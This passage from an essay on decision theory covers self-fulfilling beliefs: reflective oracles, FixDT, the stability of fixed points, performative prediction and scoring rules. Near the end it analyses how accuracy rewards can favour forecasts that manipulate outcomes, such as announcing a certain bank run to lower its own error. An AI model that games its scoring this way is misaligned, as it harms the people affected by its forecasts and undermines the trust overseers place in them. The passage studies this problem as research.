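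A set may also be too vague to act on. If a hunter thinks the other's probability of choosing stag is somewhere between 0.10 and 0.90, the expected value of stag is somewhere between 0.4 and 3.6, while hare is worth 3. The hunter needs another rule to decide. For example, a hunter who prefers the act with the better worst case would choose hare.

### Does a shared oracle assume what it should explain?

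The hunters coordinate only if they use the same oracle. Suppose both would choose stag under one hunter's oracle and hare under the other's. Each is a valid reflective oracle, correct about all programs that use it, but the first hunter goes after the stag alone and gets nothing.

One can therefore object that reflective oracles don't explain how players arrive at an equilibrium, because the players already share a device that contains one. The Future of Humanity Institute described the oracles more favourably, as letting players reach an equilibrium "by their own faculties (rather than by fiat or assumption)." This is partly right, because each agent maximises its own expected utility and nobody tells it to play its part in an equilibrium. But the agreement between the agents' expectations doesn't come from their own faculties.

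Wyeth and colleagues are more cautious. They call the shared oracle a critical assumption and find it hard to justify for people. They tentatively suggest that it might suit members of a common culture or the parts of a single mind.

How strong the objection is depends on the game. One round of Matching Pennies has only one equilibrium, so Even and Odd could use different oracles and still play that equilibrium. Differences between oracles matter when a game has several equilibria, or when programs that never halt affect the players' choices.

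Defenders can reply that any common prior involves the same assumption. Economists routinely assume that players start from the same probabilities and rarely explain why. With the reflective universal inductor, agents that use the same inductor oracle also have the same prior, so the two assumptions coincide.

The reply is only partly convincing, because an ordinary common prior covers matters like the weather or the number of stags in the forest. Two hunters can agree about all of that and still be in any of the three equilibria. A shared oracle also settles what the hunters expect of each other, so the fair comparison is with a common prior that covers the players' own acts. Robert Aumann proved in 1987 that rational players with such a prior play a correlated equilibrium, and the prior specifies which one. The shared oracle is no worse than this stronger assumption, but neither explains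 where the agreement comes from.

A reasoner alone in its world has no other reasoner to disagree with. Wyeth and colleagues think it is sensible for such a reasoner to use one oracle for its beliefs about both itself and its environment, and they expect their convergence results to hold even if the environment makes no oracle calls. But the reasoner can still face the same choice as M. If it finishes a task when it expects to finish and gives up when it expects to give up, either expectation is correct.

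## Can a reasoner learn its fixed points, and are the stable ones good?

A rule can pick out the best fixed point without giving the reasoner any way to reach it. A reasoner that learns from experience starts with some belief and adjusts it after seeing what happens. Where it ends up depends on how the reaction function behaves near each fixed point.

### Stable and unstable fixed points

Suppose a forecaster announces that a motion will pass with probability p, and each of three committee members then independently votes for it with probability p. The motion needs at least two votes, so it passes with probability

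f(p) = 3p²(1 − p) + p³ = 3p² − 2p³.

The equation f(p) = p has the solutions 0, ½ and 1. A forecaster who starts at 0.6, and keeps replacing the forecast with the probability it makes correct, goes through these values:

0.6, 0.648, 0.716, 0.803, 0.899, 0.972, 0.998, …

From 0.4, the forecasts fall towards 0 in the same way. The fixed points 0 and 1 are stable, meaning nearby beliefs return to them when we apply f repeatedly. The fixed point ½ is unstable, because any belief slightly above or below it moves away.

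Near a fixed point, each application of f multiplies the distance to it by roughly the slope of f at that point. The fixed point is stable if this slope is between −1 and 1, and unstable if it is outside that range. Here the slope is 6p(1 − p), which is 0 at p = 0 and p = 1, and 1.5 at p = 1/2.

Smaller adjustments can let a forecaster converge where full corrections fail. When f(p) = 1 − p, full corrections from 0.3 alternate between 0.7 and 0.3 forever, but a forecaster who moves halfway to the correct probability reaches 0.5 in a single step. With small enough steps, a forecaster can converge to any fixed point where the slope is below 1, however steeply f falls.

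Economists use this second criterion. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) explains that people forecast with a believed law of the economy, and their decisions then produce an actual law. Beliefs that match the law they produce are a rational-expectations equilibrium. Gradual learning leads to this equilibrium from nearby beliefs if the equilibrium is "expectationally stable". When the belief is a single number, this means that the map from believed law to actual law has a slope below 1 at the equilibrium.

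### Choosing the best fixed point

*FixDT*, Abram Demski's essay that treats the reaction function itself as the agent's belief, also proposes a decision rule. The agent must settle on a fixed point of its reaction function and, if there are several, choose the one with the highest expected utility. If an agent wants the committee's motion to pass and the members will read its belief, it should therefore become certain that the motion will pass.

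Demski's motivating case is magic that works only for people who believe in it. An agent with an ordinary prior already believes or disbelieves in the magic, so whether it has the useful belief is a matter of luck. An agent that starts from a reaction function can see that either belief would be correct if it held it, and pick the useful one.

The theory can treat all actions this way. Suppose we wire a robot's motor to run with probability f(p), where p is the probability the robot assigns to the motor running and f is the committee's function. A robot that wants the motor to run settles on p = 1, and the motor runs. The robot needs no separate list of actions, because an action is a part of the world that responds to the robot's beliefs.

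This is an advantage only if the robot can learn which parts of the world respond. Otherwise its designers must supply the reaction function, which is no easier than supplying a list of actions. Demski doubts the robot can learn this function, and gives the following argument as a sketch, not a proof.

### A hypothesis that never faces a test

The robot's reaction function is a weighted average of hypotheses, each of which is itself a reaction function. The robot settles on a fixed point of the average and observes whether the motor runs. It then gives more weight to the hypotheses that were pulling its probability towards what happened.

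Suppose the robot has two equally weighted hypotheses, the true function f and h(p) = p/2. Their average has only one fixed point, 0, so the robot settles on 0 and the motor stays off. Both hypotheses gave this outcome probability 1, so their weights don't change. The same thing happens in every later round, and the robot never finds out that it could have run the motor.

Whether the robot falls into this trap depends on the initial weights. If f starts with a weight of 0.9, the average has another fixed point at about 0.94. The robot chooses it, the motor runs 99% of the time, and h, which predicted 47%, soon loses its weight. If f starts with a weight below 0.8, the average's only fixed point is 0, and the mistake is permanent.

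The agent that never took the $10 note was in a similar position, but it could have taken the note as an experiment. The robot can't experiment with a belief that its present hypotheses rule out, because the theory requires it to hold a fixed point of their average. Demski compares this to a weakness of futarchy, a proposal to make decisions by prediction market. A trader can block an option by betting heavily that it would turn out badly. Because the option isn't chosen, the market refunds the bet and the trader loses no money.

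### Which fixed points leave evidence

Demski thinks stable fixed points may still be learnable. If the robot's average has a fixed point at 0.9, the motor runs 97% of the time, so hypotheses that pull towards 1 gain weight. But a robot at 0.51 sees the motor run 51.5% of the time, which favours hypotheses that pull it further from ½. At exactly ½, the true hypothesis makes no correction, so it gains no weight.

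A review published with *FixDT* describes an agent that watches two switches over time. It controls one and the other is a fair coin, but it doesn't know which is which. Under each hypothesis, a different switch is controllable, and that switch will be up with probability ½ + ½∛(2x − 1) if the agent assigns probability x to its being up. If the agent expects both switches to be up more often than not, only the one it controls will be, and the correct hypothesis will gain weight.

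This example avoids Demski's problem because the cube root is infinitely steep at ½. The average keeps a fixed point above ½ for the agent to choose, however little weight the true hypothesis has. If the switch responded like the robot's motor, with a slope of 1.5, equal weights would leave ½ as the only fixed point. Both hypotheses would then predict two fair coins, and the agent would learn nothing. So stability makes learning possible but doesn't guarantee it.

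There is a convergence theorem for a much simpler learner. Suppose a forecaster uses Laplace's rule, and each success happens with probability f(p), where p is the current forecast. This process is a generalised Pólya urn, which *A survey of random processes with reinforcement* describes as an urn where the chance of drawing a red ball is a function of the proportion of red balls. On average, each draw moves the forecast from p towards f(p). *The two-nest ants process on triangle-series-parallel graphs* (2026) restates the main result: if f has a continuous derivative, the proportion converges with probability 1 to a fixed point where the slope of f is at most 1.

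With the committee's function, the forecast from Laplace's rule therefore converges to 0 or 1, never ½. *On some generalized reinforced random walks on integers* (2008) adds that every stable fixed point has a positive probability of being the limit. Here 0 and 1 are equally likely, and the results of the first few motions have the most influence on which one is reached. If the first motion passes, the next forecast is 2/3, which gives the second motion a 74% chance of passing. The theorem supports Demski's guess about which fixed points a learner can reach. But this learner has no model of its own influence, so it can't aim for the better fixed point.

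### Bank runs and other remedies

A stable fixed point can be terrible even when an unstable one is excellent. In Demski's example, a news network publishes honest forecasts of the number of bank runs and, when several forecasts would be correct, chooses the one with the fewest runs. But there are always about 5% more runs than it forecasts. A forecast of 100 leads to 105 runs, so the network raises its next forecast to 105, which leads to about 110. A forecast of no runs would be correct too, but it is unstable, and honest corrections move the network's forecasts away from it.

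The executives could tell reporters to publish 10% less than their honest estimate. Each published figure would then be 0.9 × 1.05 = 0.945 times the previous one, and the runs would slowly die out. Demski objects that the published figures would no longer be honest forecasts, so the network would give up the accuracy that made them worth publishing. Demski adds that viewers who notice the bias can correct for it, which would restore the 5% growth.

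We could instead put the bias in the machinery that responds to the belief. If a motor runs with exactly the robot's probability p, every p is a fixed point and none is stable. If it runs with probability p + 0.1(1 − p), the only fixed point is 1, and it is stable. But then the motor has to be built around what the robot wants. Demski points out that we might as well let the motor choose the best action given the robot's beliefs, which is ordinary decision theory again.

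Both remedies adapt an idea from active inference, a theory of the brain in which goals are optimistic predictions. *agents as webs of beliefs*, a 2026 essay that builds on FixDT, shows the problem with simply assigning the goal a high probability. A runner has a 36% chance of winning a race after training and a 4% chance otherwise, and expects to train with probability 25%, so the chance of winning is 12%. If the runner fixes the chance of winning at 28%, the probability of training has to rise to 75% to make the beliefs consistent. But someone who wants to win should train for certain, and no probability of training is consistent with a chance of winning above 36%.

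The essay's alternative is a weak upward pull on the probability of winning. Evidence constrains the 36% and the 4%, but not the probability of training, because any value for it is self-fulfilling. Even a tiny pull can therefore move the probability of training to 1. The agent also doesn't need to find every fixed point before it acts.

The essay acknowledges that such an agent may get stuck in a local equilibrium, and this can happen to the robot with the motor. If we add a constant pull of 0.05 to f, a robot that starts at 0 settles at about 0.06. It needs a pull of almost 0.1 to escape. A weak pull is enough for the runner because every probability of training is self-consistent, so there is no stable bad belief to escape from.

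### Retraining

A version of this problem arises in machine learning when a company fits a model to data, people react to the model's predictions, and the company fits a new model to the changed data. In *Performative Prediction*, the paper that started the field Hardt and Mendler-Dünner later surveyed, Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020) studied when this retraining converges. They call a model performatively stable if it is the best model for the data it produces, so that retraining returns the same model. For a single probability and an accuracy measure like squared error, a performatively stable model is a self-consistent belief, but not necessarily a stable fixed point in the sense used above.

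Their condition for convergence is ε < γ/β, where ε measures how far the data shift when the model changes, γ is the minimum curvature of the loss function, and β limits how quickly the loss function's gradient can change. Each round of retraining then multiplies the distance between any two models by at most εβ/γ, which is less than 1, so by Banach's theorem there is exactly one fixed point and retraining converges to it. For squared error on a single probability, γ equals β, so the condition is that the absolute value of the slope of f stays below 1 by some margin.

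Retraining can fail if we drop any of the assumptions. For example, let a model be a number θ between −1 and 1 with loss yθ, which has no curvature, and let the outcome y be εθ. If θ is positive, the best reply to the resulting data is −1, and the best reply to that is 1. Retraining then alternates between −1 and 1 forever, however small ε is.

*Retraining Seeks Stable Signals* (Hardt, 2026) shows how to make retraining converge when the feedback is strong and positive. Suppose visitors watch a video for 2 minutes plus 1.5 times the predicted watch time. Starting from 0, retraining predicts 2, 5, 9.5 and so on without limit. A penalty on large predictions can halve each new prediction, and the predictions then converge to 4 minutes. The method still ranks videos correctly by quality if the feedback is equally strong for all of them. But the final prediction is not self-consistent, because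 predicting 4 minutes leads to 8 minutes of watching.

Another result in the paper, more directly relevant to Demski's argument, is that three successive predictions are enough to identify a linear reaction function. Suppose that near ½ the function is f(p) = 1.5p − 0.25, which has an unstable fixed point at ½. Retraining from 0.6 gives 0.65 and then 0.725. The second change is 1.5 times the first, so the slope is 1.5, and solving 0.65 = 1.5 × 0.6 + c gives c = −0.25. The forecaster can then calculate the fixed point and announce ½ as its next prediction.

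So an unstable fixed point can be learnable if the forecaster is willing to publish forecasts it does not expect to be correct. FixDT forbids this. The method also requires a linear f and enough cases at each forecast to measure f(p) accurately, whereas an embedded reasoner usually sees one outcome for each belief it holds. Still, this suggests that much of the learning problem comes from requiring the agent to be self-consistent while it is still learning.

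### An accurate forecast can be the least informative one

Perdomo and colleagues contrast stable models with performatively optimal ones, which have the lowest loss on the data they produce. In a simplified case of their coin example, the coin lands heads with probability 0.7 + 0.2θ when the forecast is ½ + θ. The stable forecast is 0.75, which equals the resulting probability of heads. The optimal forecast is about 0.83, although it raises the true probability only to about 0.77. It has a lower expected squared error (0.183 instead of 0.188) because it makes the coin slightly more predictable. If the loss function is strongly curved and the model's influence is weak, the stable and optimal models must be close together.

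Almost perfectly calibrated forecasts can have about the largest expected error possible. *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events* describes an event whose probability is p + 0.01 after a forecast p of at most ½, and p − 0.01 after a higher one. Correcting the forecast from either side moves it towards ½. A forecaster who randomises between ½ and a number just above it is almost perfectly calibrated, but makes the event about as unpredictable as a coin toss. The expected squared error is about ¼, the largest that any forecast can produce here, whereas announcing 0 or 1 gives an error of only 0.01.

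A forecaster doesn't need to know f to become calibrated. K29, an algorithm in the same paper, considers each possible forecast p and adds up its past errors (outcome minus forecast), giving more weight to past cases that resemble the present one and had forecasts near p. It then looks for a p where this total is zero. If the total is positive at p = 1, it forecasts 1, and if the total is negative at p = 0, it forecasts 0. The new error then can't reinforce the old ones, whatever the outcome. To turn the algorithm's record into a single predictor, the forecaster picks one of its past forecasting rules at random each time it makes a prediction. A hundred times as much data reduces the remaining error to about a tenth.

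*The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction* (Farina and Perdomo, 2026) extends this to every no-regret algorithm, meaning one whose average loss eventually comes close to that of the best single model in hindsight. Each such algorithm converges to a performatively stable, randomised mixture of models, however people react to the predictions. Finding a stable model without randomising is PPAD-hard in general. Like the coin toss between 0.49 and 0.51, a stable mixture doesn't give an embedded reasoner a single belief to act on.

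### Paying for accuracy

Rewarding a reasoner for accuracy doesn't by itself ensure that it reports a fixed point. A scoring rule is proper if an honest report maximises the expected score when the report doesn't affect the event. Oesterheld and colleagues show that when the report does affect the event, proper scoring rules need not reward self-consistent reports.

The linear example f(p) = 0.2 + 0.5p, whose only fixed point is 0.4, shows this. The expected squared error of a report p is 0.2 + 0.1p, so the best report is 0, even though the forecaster knows that the true probability is then 0.2.

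To see where the error comes from, let G(q) be the expected score of an honest report when the event has probability q, and let g be the slope of G. Under a proper rule, a report p has an expected score of G(p) + g(p)(f(p) − p). At the best report, unless it is 0 or 1, the derivative of this expression is zero:

g′(p)(f(p) − p) + g(p)f′(p) = 0.

At a fixed point the first term vanishes, so a fixed point can be the best report only if the forecast has no effect there to a first approximation, or if g happens to be zero. Oesterheld and colleagues prove that if we draw f at random from a suitably smooth distribution, then with probability 1 no fixed point that gives every outcome a positive probability is optimal.

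The equation also gives the size of the error, |f(p) − p| = |f′(p)| · |g(p)|/g′(p). If the best report is 0 or 1, the right-hand side is an upper bound. For squared error, |g|/g′ is the distance from p to ½, so in the linear example the bound is 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25, and the actual error is 0.2. If |f′| never exceeds some L < 1, the report's distance from the fixed point is at most its error divided by 1 − L. In the example this is 0.2/0.5 = 0.4, which equals the actual distance between the report, 0, and the fixed point, 0.4.

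With two outcomes, a designer can make the error as small as desired by choosing a rule for which g grows exponentially, but the incentives are then very uneven. To keep the error below 0.01 when the slope can be as large as 0.5, g has to grow like e^(50p). A small misreport near 2/3 then lowers the forecaster's expected score about 4,000 times as much as the same misreport near ½. Oesterheld and colleagues prove that every rule with such a guarantee has incentives that vary exponentially. With three or more outcomes, no proper rule can make the error arbitrarily small. In their simulations with five outcomes and 948 random linear reaction functions, reports that maximised the quadratic score were on average 0.10 from the true distribution and 0.15 from the fixed point.

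A scoring rule can also reward a forecaster for causing harm. In their bank-run example, a newspaper's forecast p makes the probability of a run p − 1.5(p − 0.1)(p − 0.6)(p − 0.9), so forecasts of 0.1, 0.6 and 0.9 are self-consistent. Forecasts of 0.1 and 0.9 both have an expected squared error of 0.09. Announcing that a run is certain makes its probability 0.946 and lowers the expected error to 0.054. No other forecast scores better, even though this one overstates the probability of a run and is disastrous for the bank.

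Alternatively, we can stop rewarding the forecaster for its influence. We hold the event's probability at the value the last forecast produced, reward the next forecast for matching it, and repeat. This process can settle only at a fixed point. Oesterheld and colleagues find that no-regret learning and prediction markets with many small traders also lead to fixed points or close to them. The forecaster then has no reason to prefer one fixed point over another, so the first forecast determines which one it reaches. In the bank's case, a first forecast of 0.55 leads down to 0.1, and a first forecast of 0.65 leads up to 0.9.
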